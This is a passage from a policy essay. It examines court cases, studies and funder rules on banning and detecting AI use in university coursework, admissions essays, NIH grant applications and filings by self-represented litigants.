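The best-known American case also involved an autistic student. Orion Newby entered Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, in August 2024 and joined its Bridges programme, which provides paid tutoring and other support for autistic students. Newby's history professor, Micah Oelze, knew this. Oelze's syllabus banned all use of AI, "not even for brainstorming".

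In November, Newby submitted an essay on Christianity and Islam after working on it with a Bridges tutor. Oelze gave it a zero and reported Newby for an academic integrity violation. The report cited a Turnitin score of 100% AI-generated, according to the Supreme Court, Nassau County, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). Oelze told the court that the score was not conclusive on its own. Newsday reported that Oelze also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student and said it strayed from the course's focus and cited works that Oelze hadn't assigned. Oelze wrote that Newby had admitted using Grammarly at their only meeting, but Newby said he had mentioned only tutors' help with grammar.

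Newby denied using AI and sent the university results from two other detectors that had classed the essay as human-written. On 3 December the academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Adelphi called this penalty "nondisciplinary", but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion.

Oelze had expected LaCombe's office to examine the file and reach its own decision, but emailed Newby the next day that the system apparently "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Oelze encouraged Newby to write back and disagree. Newby appealed, pointing out that he'd had neither a fair hearing nor an adviser. The appeal went to LaCombe, who rejected it two days later on the ground that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

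Newby sued in July 2025. In such a case a New York judge doesn't decide who wrote the essay, only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules. On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled for Newby and gave four reasons:

- Oelze's email had undermined the accusation on which the whole case depended, which left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason".
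- Adelphi's Student Bill of Rights promised an adviser of the student's choice, and Newby never had one. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, and Marber disagreed.
- LaCombe had not considered the two detector results in Newby's favour.
- LaCombe had decided both the charge and the appeal, which made the promised right of appeal meaningless.

Marber ordered Adelphi to expunge the violation from Newby's record and cancelled the sanction. Newby had also asked for his tuition back but did not get it.

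The first reason concerns the evidence in this one case, and the last three concern procedure. Marber did not rule on the reliability of Turnitin or of detectors in general. Marber also did not rule on whether Newby used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found he did not. Marber even treated detector results as evidence that an official must consider, faulting LaCombe for ignoring two of them. Despite its name, New York's Supreme Court is a trial court, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow the decision.

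Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) suggests that Adelphi could probably have settled the question of authorship itself by interviewing the tutors and examining the files. It also suggests that the university didn't do so because it saw the matter as nondisciplinary. Calling a case nondisciplinary can therefore hurt a student, because it removes the safeguards but leaves a finding that counts against them in a later case.

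Few students could afford to spend what Newby's family did to remove a workshop from his record. His mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. Newby also had a tutor who had worked on the essay, parents who ran the essay through the extra detectors, and a lawyer who had once been an acting US attorney.

### Findings that stood

Five days after the Newby ruling, another court upheld a much heavier penalty. In August 2024, Haishan Yang, an international doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, took an eight-hour qualifying exam that allowed class materials but prohibited AI. Four faculty graders suspected he had used ChatGPT. They gave it the exam questions and found that its answers and Yang's had near-identical examples and phrasing, with some exact matches, according to a law firm's summary, LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process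 in AI Misconduct Case* (2025).

The university let Yang choose between accepting expulsion and having a formal hearing, and he chose the hearing. He submitted a 35-page defence, and an advocate from the university's student advocacy service represented him. Both sides questioned witnesses before a panel of faculty and students. The panel unanimously found it more likely than not that Yang had used AI, and ordered his expulsion. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony. It did not rely on detector evidence.

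Yang objected that the panel had limited his cross-examination and that the university had shared a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The Minnesota Court of Appeals found that he had received months of notice and a full hearing, and it upheld the university's decision on 2 February 2026. A federal judge had dismissed a separate lawsuit in October 2025.

Yang had most of the protections Newby lacked, including an advocate, a hearing, and an appeal to someone who hadn't decided the case. The courts reached opposite results largely because Minnesota followed its procedure and Adelphi didn't, so neither ruling settles whether the accusation was true. Comparing Yang's answers with ChatGPT's was better evidence than a score because the panel could read both, but two answers to a standard question can be similar for innocent reasons. The panel's trust in the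 graders is harder to defend, because confident readers often guessed wrong in earlier experiments.

A year earlier, Yang had submitted homework that included the words "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai", TechSpot reported. He said he had used AI only to check his English, and he received a warning.

The OIA has also let findings stand. One student told the examiners during a viva that AI had helped write their dissertation. They hadn't mentioned it on the declaration form, so the university gave them zero. The student complained that they had received no credit for being honest. The OIA thought the penalty was proportionate, partly because a previous misconduct case had drawn the student's attention to the rules. The decision is fair to this student, but others who hear of it may conclude that it's safer to admit nothing in a viva.

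### Sanctions and appeals

Under the OIA's guidance, a university has to explain why it chose a penalty and why a lighter one would not be enough. The same penalty can also harm one student far more than another. Expulsion ends an American doctoral student's degree, but for Yang it also terminated the federal record behind his international student status, and with it his legal right to stay in the country. An accused student on a visa may therefore need immigration advice as well as help with the misconduct case, and may have to leave before any court has ruled.

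On appeal, more of the burden often falls on the student, who has to identify a flaw in the decision within a short deadline. That is hard if the university gave no reasons, which is why the OIA criticised missing reasons in several of its cases. Complaining to the OIA is free and far quicker than Newby's lawsuit, but the OIA took 81 days on average to process a complaint in 2025, which may be too long for a student waiting to graduate or renew a visa. Across all subjects, one in five students who complained in 2025 got a favourable outcome, according to Advance HE's *Governance News Alert*.

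Few of these complaints concern AI. In 2026 the OIA's *System under strain highlighted* reported that AI had not been an area of rapid growth in its casework. The OIA suggests that students may be less likely to complain when a university responds to a first offence with teaching instead of a heavy penalty. Some students with good grounds may also give up before complaining because they lack the time, the English or the confidence to continue.

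### Who says they were falsely accused

The 2023 survey of American teenagers asked about actual false accusations, while newer surveys measure the fear of being accused. In a 2026 poll by YouGov and Studiosity, a company that sells study support to universities, 75% of students who used AI were stressed about false accusations from detectors, as were 81% of international students. A Studiosity employee gave these figures in a comment on Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students*, an article about international students in British universities. Studiosity has an interest in the result, but the fear is plausible.

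Accusations have become a large part of some advisers' work. The Eyeopener (2026) reported that one office at Toronto Metropolitan University had about 400 consultations with students between May and December 2025, of which 120 concerned academic misconduct. The most common allegation in these cases was that a student had used AI to write all or part of an assignment. The office also said cases were taking longer.

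An accusation does harm even if the university later drops it. *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (Curtis and White, 2026) describes a large 2024 survey of students who had faced formal investigations, one of the first attempts to measure the emotional effects. Some of those students had presumably cheated, but honest students go through the same investigation, and Newby thought at first that he was going to be arrested.

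None of these sources reports how many visa holders lose their status after an AI finding, or compares accusation rates for disabled and other students at a university. Individual cases do show that ordinary procedures can fail disabled students, for example when someone with severe anxiety cannot attend a hearing, or when an essay is judged not to "sound like" a student who writes with tutors.

### Why some universities keep detectors and others drop them

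The case for detectors starts with how much AI writing students submit. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* quotes a survey in which 94% of British undergraduates used generative AI for assessed work in 2026. The share who put AI text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12%. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) reports Turnitin's estimates that more than half of Australian university assignments involved AI and that 10% of these submissions were more than 80% AI-written. Turnitin sells the detector behind those figures, and a high score can reflect use that the student declared. Still, if a university does nothing, students who write their own essays must compete with students who submit AI text.

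Teachers will still form hunches about essays after the software is removed, and, as Yang's case shows, a panel can expel a student without relying on a detector. The philosopher James Brusseau told Newsday that whether false flags are tolerable depends partly on the penalty. An honest student who only has to redo the work under supervision will do well and lose little. That is a good argument for mild penalties, though supervised writing is harder for a student who needs extra time or a tutor.

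Do also cites a study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments. With a sample that small, the actual false positive rate could still be almost 2%.

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector because of the number of papers it could wrongly flag. Turnitin claimed that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written papers, and Vanderbilt had run around 75,000 papers through the company's software in the previous year. At that rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 papers if all of them were human-written. If AI had written a fifth of them, it would still have wrongly flagged about 600.

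Other universities have done the same, including UCLA and UC San Diego in 2024, the University of Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin University in January 2026, according to Aformeziem. Waterloo cited unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations. In *From policing provenance to designing for evidence*, Ansari (2026) examined 55 policy documents, mostly from universities. Of the 23 that took a position on detection, 16 rejected detectors, five allowed them only as an indicator and one required them. Ansari chose the documents by hand and nearly half were British, so the counts don't describe universities in general. In a survey of 96 Australian education organisations by the software company ReadyTech, 42.7% said they were introducing AI detection (The Educator, *43.8% of education providers expect AI integrity issues to worsen*).

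The most defensible use of a detector is probably to prompt a conversation, with a rule that the score cannot count as evidence afterwards. Such a rule is hard to enforce because the score can influence how someone reads the essay. Oelze had never seen a higher Turnitin score than Newby's, and nobody can know how he would have read the essay without seeing it.

### Process evidence and oral checks

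Universities that give up detectors still need a way to find out who wrote an essay. The usual proposals are checking process evidence (notes, drafts and a document's version history) and asking the student to explain the work in conversation. In Ansari's sample, 21 of the 55 documents mentioned one or the other.

Process evidence helps an honest student accused of cheating. A document history showing three weeks of work, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, is a far better defense against a detector's result than a second detector's score. But a student can fake such a record by copying out an AI's essay by hand over several evenings, or by asking the AI to write rough drafts as well. Charles Knight, replying to Aformeziem, argues that none of these records works as a safeguard for take-home essays.

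Keeping such records is also easier for some writers than others. A student who types into one online document gets a version history automatically, while one who plans on paper, dictates, or moves between library computers has less to show. Someone who drafts in Korean and translates may have excellent notes that the panel cannot read, and the final English will appear in the file all at once, as it would if an AI had written it. If the rules allow translation, permitted help will look like cheating in the record.

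It seems fairest to let students use process evidence in their defence without treating its absence as a sign of guilt. The university would have to ask for the evidence early, read it, and explain in writing why it was or wasn't convincing. This would have helped in at least three of the OIA cases, and it costs much less than a lawsuit.

A viva can't settle authorship alone, since it tests whether the student understands the essay. A student can study an essay that AI wrote and defend it well, while another who wrote every word may forget the details after four months or freeze in front of three professors. Second-language speakers have to answer in their weaker language, at someone else's pace. The format is also hard for students who stammer, and for many who are autistic or have anxiety disorders. Universities could reduce these problems by holding the viva soon after submission, sending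 the questions in advance, allowing an adviser to attend, and accepting written answers where a disability makes speaking difficult.

Talking to every student would be fairer than questioning only those who look suspicious, because nobody would have to single out students with unusual prose. But it is expensive. A five-minute conversation with each of 300 students takes 25 hours, and many American adjuncts, the part-time lecturers who do much of the teaching, earn roughly $2,000 for a whole course. Aformeziem accepts that every credible alternative to detection software takes more staff time per student, and thinks this is why universities adopted the software. Brusseau says that an AI can now conduct oral exams and ask follow-up questions, which would cut the cost. A university would first have to check that the AI marks hesitant or accented speakers fairly.

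Some teachers again have students write in class with pencil and paper. This makes AI use difficult and leaves little to investigate, but it also measures speed and handwriting, and slower writers lose the dictionary, tutor and extra time they rely on. Ansari's review supports testing unaided ability in some assessments and allowing AI in others. For example, a history student might write one supervised essay, with extra time if needed, and several others at home with whatever language help the course allows. The lecturer would then have much less reason to report anyone for the home essays.

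## Bans in competitive selection: admissions essays and grant applications

Admissions offices and grant agencies can't accept every good application, whereas a lecturer can pass every student in a class. One applicant's use of AI therefore changes the chances of all the others, including those who obeyed a ban.

Suppose 400 equally good applicants compete for 100 places, so each has a 25% chance if nobody uses AI. Half of them then break the ban, and the extra polish makes them twice as likely to get in as the rest. The rule-breakers' chances rise to 33% and everyone else's fall to 17%, although the essays of those who followed the ban are as good as before. If all 400 use AI, each applicant's chance returns to 25%.

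More generally, let c be the overall success rate, u the share of applicants who use AI, and r how many times as likely a user is to succeed as an equally good applicant who obeys. Then

chance for an applicant who obeys = c / (1 − u + u × r)

People who obey the ban lose out whenever r is above 1. But if evaluators recognise AI writing and dislike it, r falls below 1 and the people who obey gain. At r = 0.5, the two groups in the example swap chances. An unenforced ban can therefore hurt or help the people who obey it, depending on how evaluators react to AI text. Recent estimates of that reaction in admissions and grant funding differ.

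### A master's programme that banned AI

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation. From 2023, the first application cycle after ChatGPT's release, the statement also ruled out generative AI. The admissions office did not run essays through a detector or look systematically for violations.

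The researchers later ran the detector GPTZero on the essays and counted only those it classed as AI-written with high confidence. The share of applicants with at least one such essay rose from 22% in 2023 to 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. False positives explain little of this, since GPTZero flagged only about 1% of applicants in the three cycles before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues also found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones. In 2025 it flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic applicants.

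A flagged essay may still contain the applicant's own ideas, because GPTZero's "AI written" class includes human drafts that an AI has rewritten. An applicant who wrote five drafts in clumsy English and had ChatGPT rewrite them all could be among the 69%. But difficulty with English can't be the whole explanation. AI use hardly varied with applicants' GRE verbal scores, and the gap between international and domestic applicants was larger than the gap between those who submitted an English test score and those who didn't.

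To measure essay quality, the researchers had a language model grade each essay on seven criteria, from grammar to evidence of leadership. They weighted the seven grades using ratings from five admissions officers, who each rated up to 100 essays. The resulting scores correlated fairly well with the officers' ratings (0.70).

Writing quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially for international applicants. The largest gains were in grammar, style and clarity, where international applicants had improved about twice as much as domestic applicants by 2025. Gains in content were smaller, and some had begun before ChatGPT. The pattern held after adjustment for the rest of each application, so stronger applicants alone do not explain it. AI seems to have helped these applicants roughly as a paid editor helps people who can afford one.

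### What a flagged essay cost

In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, the programme admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than other applicants, even though their essays were better. The table gives three estimates of the difference.

| What the estimate takes into account | Change in admission chance per flagged essay |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −7.7 percentage points |
| About 400 facts from the application | −1.5 points |
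| The same facts and the quality of the essays | −2.6 points |

Most of the raw gap disappears in the second row, so applicants who used AI also tended to have weaker applications in other respects. For that row, Isley and colleagues used double machine learning. They trained one model to predict how many AI essays each applicant would submit, given their grades, test scores, work history and recommendation letters, and another to predict whether the programme would admit them. They then checked whether applicants who submitted more AI essays than predicted were also admitted less often than predicted.

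Applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 flagged essays on average, so their total loss was about 3.5 points. Among applicants whose essays were equally good (last row), the loss was about 6 points. The difference suggests that AI's polish offset part of the loss from being flagged.

The causal claim is fairly strong for a study without an experiment, because the researchers had every document that the admissions officers saw. Anything else that influenced the decision must have been in those documents but missing from the 400 facts. For example, if AI makes an applicant's life story more generic in ways that the seven grades don't capture, officers may have rejected essays for being dull, regardless of who wrote them. The estimate for 2023 alone was also too imprecise to rule out zero. The researchers left out the 2025 decisions because the programme overhauled its admissions process after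 seeing their early results. A public policy programme may also not be typical of others.

### How well the staff could tell

Nobody was officially checking for AI use, so the penalty needs an explanation. The same five officers had also rated, on a six-point scale, how likely each essay was to have been written by AI. GPTZero classified half of the 100 essays as AI-written and half as human-written, and the two groups came from applicants with similar profiles.

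The officers' ratings had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.70. This means that a randomly chosen AI essay had about a 70% chance of being rated higher on the scale than a randomly chosen human essay, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1, so the officers did better than chance, but their ratings are poor grounds for rejecting anybody. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

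The percentages that Isley and colleagues report imply that the officers placed about a third of the human essays and about 70% of the AI essays on the "AI" side of the scale. At those rates, if AI had written 30% of the essays in a pool, about half of the essays the officers suspected would be the applicants' own work.

Essays that raters suspected of being AI-written also received lower marks. Each step up the scale towards "very likely AI" went with a quality rating about 0.11 points lower out of six, after adjusting for the language model's grades and the applicant's background. Once the researchers accounted for suspicion, GPTZero's classification of the essay made no detectable difference to the rating. An applicant who wrote every word but sounded like ChatGPT would presumably lose as many marks as one who had used it.

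### Who gained and who lost

Applicants who obeyed this ban probably did not lose by it on average. Because the number of places is fixed, a penalty on AI users slightly improves everyone else's chances. This runs against the common fear that an unenforced ban rewards cheats, at least for 2023 and 2024 and for AI use that a detector can recognise. Applicants whose AI use was undetectable are counted as compliant in the data, and some of them may have gained a good deal.

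International applicants got the most from AI and were also the most exposed to the penalty, because they used it nearly twice as often. The estimates do not separate international from domestic applicants, so it is unclear whether officers marked down suspected essays from international applicants more heavily. International applicants who obeyed the bans may have been in the weakest position, because they were competing against rivals whose English AI had improved, and an officer could still mistake their careful, formal sentences for AI writing.

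The ban also did not stop people from hiring help. The signed statement covered prohibited human assistance too, but officers had much less reason to suspect a consultant's prose because it doesn't sound like ChatGPT. Applicants who paid for prohibited help were therefore less likely to be caught than those who used a free chatbot.

A rule that most applicants break and that staff enforce by instinct, often without realizing it, is hard to defend. The university could have screened essays openly and given applicants a chance to reply, or allowed language help and judged the essays on content. Either would have been fairer than letting each reader judge by how an essay sounded.

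### What NIH forbids

NIH's ban on AI in grant applications has much heavier penalties. Notice NOT-OD-25-132, released in July 2025, covers applications due from 25 September 2025. NIH will not consider an application that is "substantially developed by AI", or contains sections that are, because it does not regard these as the applicant's original ideas.

Much depends on the word "substantially", which NIH has left undefined. Wake Forest University's *Responsible Use of AI in Research and Grant Applications* says that NIH deliberately set no numeric threshold, so researchers must use their own judgement. It treats grammar and clarity edits, and feedback on text the applicant wrote, as safer uses. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) accepts AI for "limited aspects" of an application to reduce administrative burden. NIH was clearer in reminders it issued in May 2026 with the Office of Research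 Integrity (ORI), the government body that oversees misconduct cases in health research. These list editing and polishing text among the things researchers can do with AI, if their institution, journal or funder permits it (NIH, 2026).

An investigator who writes in a second language can have AI polish an NIH application, which some journals do not allow for manuscripts. It is less clear whether NIH's rule permits translation or drafting from notes. Suppose a biochemist works out an original hypothesis, dictates the reasoning in Mandarin, and has AI turn it into three pages of English. The ideas are all the biochemist's, but NIH's notice gives no guidance on translation. NIH justifies the rule by the need for original ideas, but a detector can examine only the text, so a cautious applicant will give up help that the rule may well permit.

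The clause about sections makes this worse, because an application also includes routine parts besides the scientific argument, such as descriptions of laboratory space and equipment. Under the notice's wording, using AI to draft one of these could disqualify an otherwise original proposal.

### Sanctions after an award

Under the notice, if NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to ORI to decide whether there was research misconduct and "simultaneously" disallow costs, withhold future awards, suspend the grant or terminate it. A laboratory could therefore lose its funding before ORI reaches a decision. A university with a large endowment might pay the staff until the case is over, but a small college probably could not.

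Misconduct has a higher threshold, because the researcher must have departed from accepted research practice and done so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. In the May reminders, NIH says it may consider cases where AI generated an entire application that may have misleading or copied content, or where an applicant presented invented references as real.

NIH says it will use the latest technology to detect AI-generated applications. It did not name a tool in the notice, give an error rate, or explain how an applicant could contest a result. Since even the best detectors often flag the AI polishing that NIH permits, NIH can't tell from a flag whether an applicant broke its rule.

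There is little public information about enforcement. In May 2026 NIH wrote that it had "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools and described types of misconduct, but it named no cases. It also said it did not plan to raise concerns about responsible use. ORI was still developing guidance on appropriate AI use. A ban that NIH seldom enforces can still change what careful investigators do, because few will risk a grant when the meaning of "substantially" is unclear.

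Universities now do some of the work of enforcing NIH's limits on AI use. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, which the University of California, San Francisco, updated in June 2026, requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop the application or any section of it. NIH hasn't defined substantial development, and the signed statement could count against investigators if NIH later disagrees with their judgment.

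NIH has also advised applicants to describe clearly how they used AI. That is sensible for AI that analysed data, but a researcher who states that AI helped draft the background section gives NIH evidence for rejecting the application. Applicants whose AI use is close to NIH's undefined limit therefore have a strong reason not to disclose it, since they could be disqualified, whereas under a pure disclosure rule the worst outcome is a sceptical reviewer.

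### Grant writers and people without them

The notice restricts only AI. A large laboratory can have a professional grant writer draft whole sections from a conversation with the lead scientist, and nothing in the notice counts those sections as unoriginal. An investigator at a small institution who contributes just as much, but has Claude draft the sections from equivalent notes, may have the application thrown out.

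NIH could point out that a human grant writer works slowly, costs money and doesn't produce 40 applications in a round. That is a good reason to limit the number of applications, but not to treat a single AI-drafted application as less original than one drafted by a hired writer.

New investigators have a similar problem, because they have usually seen fewer successful proposals and have less money for help. Those who are also writing in a second language need more of the assistance that falls into NIH's grey area. But unlimited AI drafting wouldn't necessarily help them either. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay on research funding, accepts that AI can reduce language barriers, but predicts an arms race if reviewers keep rewarding polished writing after it stops being a sign of competence. The advantage would then go to whoever is best at optimising a proposal,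 and established laboratories would probably still do well because they have funded applications to imitate.

### Whether AI text helps win grants

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied both successful and failed grant proposals, the latter of which researchers rarely see. Two large American research universities gave them about 4,100 confidential applications to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of research outside medicine. The researchers estimated how much of each abstract AI had modified by comparing its vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021 and AI-rewritten versions of those abstracts.

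Among proposals by the same investigator, those with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) had about a 4 percentage point higher chance of NIH funding than those with low involvement (the 25th percentile). Because each investigator's proposals were compared only with their own other proposals, a scientist's reputation could not explain the result. There was no significant difference at NSF.

In the earlier formula, r seems to have been above 1 at NIH, about 1 at NSF, and below 1 in the master's programme. A scientist who avoided AI entirely may therefore have been at a disadvantage at NIH. The proposals were for projects due to start by 2025, so practically all of them predate NIH's ban, and the difference between the agencies can't be due to their rules.

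The gain may not have required anything that NIH now forbids. The abstracts fell into two clusters, one with almost no AI involvement and another in which AI had modified roughly 10% to 15% of the sentences, an amount that could easily come from polishing. If it did, investigators can keep most of the advantage while following the rule, and those who lose out are the ones who avoid AI altogether because the wording is vague.

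Qian and colleagues present these results as associations. Investigators may use more AI on their safer proposals, which NIH may prefer anyway. The abstracts with more AI were closer to what the same agency had funded the year before. Rewriting old abstracts with AI did not move them closer in this way, so the ideas themselves seem to have been more conventional. The researchers also adapted their measure from a method designed for large collections of text, which is much less dependable for one abstract. Both universities were large and research-intensive, and the study has no information on applicants' first language.

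Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 funded abstracts from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, for 68 words and phrases that AI models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, the frequency of these terms rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI. By 2026 it had fallen well below its peak at NSF and UKRI, but at NIH, the agency with the ban, it was still rising.

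This does not prove that scientists are ignoring NIH's ban, because many awards made by mid-2026 came from applications that predate it. The words are also a poor measure of AI use over time, since newer models may use them less and writers may have learned to delete them. Naser warns against treating such markers as a stable policy tool. A funder that screened for them would mostly catch writers who didn't know which words to avoid.

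### Funders that ask for disclosure

According to Qian and colleagues, NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of generative AI and holds them responsible for accuracy and originality. Its definition of misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools. The American Heart Association, a charity that funds medical research, allows AI use if applicants disclose it.

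| | NIH | NSF | American Heart Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI editing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI drafting | Not if "substantially developed" by AI | Allowed, with responsibility for the content | Allowed |
| Disclosure | Advised | Encouraged | Required |
| Hardest thing to judge | How much AI contributed | Whether the content is accurate and original | Whether the applicant disclosed |

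NSF's approach is better for investigators without a grant writer, because it lets AI draft the text as long as the science is sound and the applicant's own. Voluntary disclosure still disadvantages honest applicants, unless NSF keeps the statements from reviewers until they have scored the proposals. The association's compulsory disclosure rule at least applies to every applicant who used AI, although the association can't verify who did.

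Funders' own use of AI can also affect applicants. NIH forbids its reviewers to use generative AI for their critiques, but in one UKRI-funded call for cybersecurity proposals, an AI tool rejected half the applications before any human read them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). In earlier experiments, language models rated the same article lower when it included a line disclosing AI use, so a funder should test its screening tool for this bias before asking applicants to disclose anything.

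### A cap that needs no judgement of authorship

The last part of NIH's notice limits each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year. Staff can enforce this limit just by counting applications, so it creates no risk that an AI detector will wrongly flag an honest applicant.

University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) explains that new applications, renewals, revisions and resubmissions all count toward the limit of six a year, and that the year depends on when NIH's advisory councils are due to consider the application. Training grants and conference grants are among the exemptions. A project led jointly by two scientists counts toward both of their limits, but a scientist can be a co-investigator on any number of applications. The head of a large laboratory could therefore have junior colleagues lead the seventh and eighth proposals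 and join them as a co-investigator, which is harder for scientists with few or no junior colleagues.

Few people need this workaround, because only 1.3% of applicants in 2024 submitted more than six applications. New investigators and small institutions will rarely reach the limit. It is most likely to hurt scientists whose salaries depend on grants and who apply constantly to keep their jobs. For them, a resubmission takes a slot that could have gone to a new idea.

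It is easier to show that the cap is fair than to show what effect it has had. A year after it began, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) described an "unprecedented number" of applications. Reviewers had handled a record 33,640 for the May 2026 council meetings. NIH already had more than 35,000 under review for January 2027, before the small-business grant deadlines.

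Applications can rise despite the cap because it affects only the few investigators who submit the most. The University of Central Florida (UCF, 2025) told its researchers that NIH expected nearly 100,000 applications in the 2026 fiscal year. If 50 investigators had each planned to submit 40, the cap would have removed 1,700, less than 2% of the total. But if AI makes writing easier and ordinary investigators submit three applications a year instead of two, the total rises by half and they stay well under the limit. Applications might have risen even more without the cap, and other pressures on researchers may also have raised the numbers, so the increase doesn't prove that the cap failed. It does suggest that the extreme cases that prompted the cap were never the main source of the workload.

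Reviewers' workload is reducing the feedback that applicants get. NIH review panels normally discuss about half of the applications they receive, but NIH has cut this to between 30% and 35% in most meetings, a change that began as a response to the 2025 government shutdown. The other applications still get written critiques from three reviewers, but no panel discussion or overall score. First-time applicants need the missing feedback to write a better second version, whereas experienced laboratory heads can often guess what went wrong.

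A cap of three applications a year would reduce submissions more than a cap of six, because it would affect far more people. It would also hurt applicants whose first attempts fail most often, unless resubmissions stopped counting. To spread money more widely, NIH has consulted on limiting how many research project grants one investigator may hold at once. NIH estimates that 10.7% of its investigators hold three or more such grants and 1.2% hold five or more, according to *FASEB Supports NIH Research Project Grant Cap with Key Safeguards* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biological societies. This limit would do little to reduce applications from everyone else, but it would curb the advantage of laboratories that can afford professional grant writers, and NIH could enforce it from its own records.

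## Court rules and people without lawyers

Someone who cites an invented case in a court filing can be fined or even lose the lawsuit. American judges have issued more than 100 orders on generative AI, from bans to disclosure requirements, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Many of these orders apply the same terms to people without lawyers as to law firms.

### Who gains most and who can check least

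*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the twenty million cases filed in US state courts each year have at least one party without a lawyer. In 2013, 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer. Self-represented people tend to have low incomes, and they have no constitutional right to a lawyer in a civil case. Yet civil procedure is designed for parties who can identify the relevant law and set out a claim in the required form.

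A chatbot can help with both in minutes, at little or no cost. It saves a lawyer some time, but it may allow a tenant to answer a landlord's claim when they otherwise could not have.

The tenant will also have trouble checking that answer, because an invented case can have a plausible name, court and date. Lawyers can look up a case in Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main subscription databases, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that self-represented litigants lack access to such databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Free websites hold many American decisions, so a careful tenant can usually find out whether a case exists. Judging whether a real case supports the argument is much harder without legal training.

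### More lawsuits and longer files

The share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11% from 2005 to the 2023 fiscal year, when it was 11.4%, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Shah and Levy (2026) report these figures in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, based on more than 4.5 million cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* compares the 2025 figure with the one from five years earlier, but nearly all of the increase came in the last two years.

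Self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year before 2023 and reached 41,490 in 2025. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs, mainly in cases that depend mostly on telling a clear story in a standard form, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. The self-represented share barely changed in complex fields such as patents. Cases brought by lawyers did not fall, so many of the new plaintiffs are probably people who would not otherwise have sued. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found a similar rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, in the share of federal civil cases that self-represented plaintiffs filed.

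Neither result proves AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no comparison group without it, and Shah and Levy claim only that the pattern is difficult to explain without AI. They also ran the detector Pangram on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample underrepresents self-represented plaintiffs, so the rate among them may be higher.

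Judges also have more to read in each case. By mid-2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The average for cases with lawyers rose too, from 18.2 to 22.5. Because there were also more self-represented cases, the total number of entries from them in each court rose by 158%. The cases did not end sooner, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

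AI does not seem to have helped self-represented plaintiffs win in court. Fewer than 1% of their cases that ended within 180 days were clear wins, both before and after ChatGPT's release. Settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, mainly because there were more cases. Some settlements probably paid people with good claims who would once have given up, while in others the defendant may have settled a bad claim because that was cheaper than fighting it. The data cannot separate the two, so they are consistent with AI widening access to justice and with AI making nuisance lawsuits easier.

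When people without lawyers use AI to file more paperwork, their opponents pay to deal with it. An employers' lawyer said in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) that defending these cases costs about 10% to 15% more than a typical employment claim. Another described getting replies to her filings within an hour. Both lawyers defend businesses, and their figures don't come from a systematic count. But an invented citation clearly wastes an opponent's money, because someone has to search for a case that doesn't exist.

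Better drafting also helps the courts. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better pleadings and more informed responses from self-represented litigants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). She has also read a brief that seemed to make sense but cited cases that did not exist.

### What the orders demand

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a federal court filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. This duty predates court orders on AI, which add to it in different ways.

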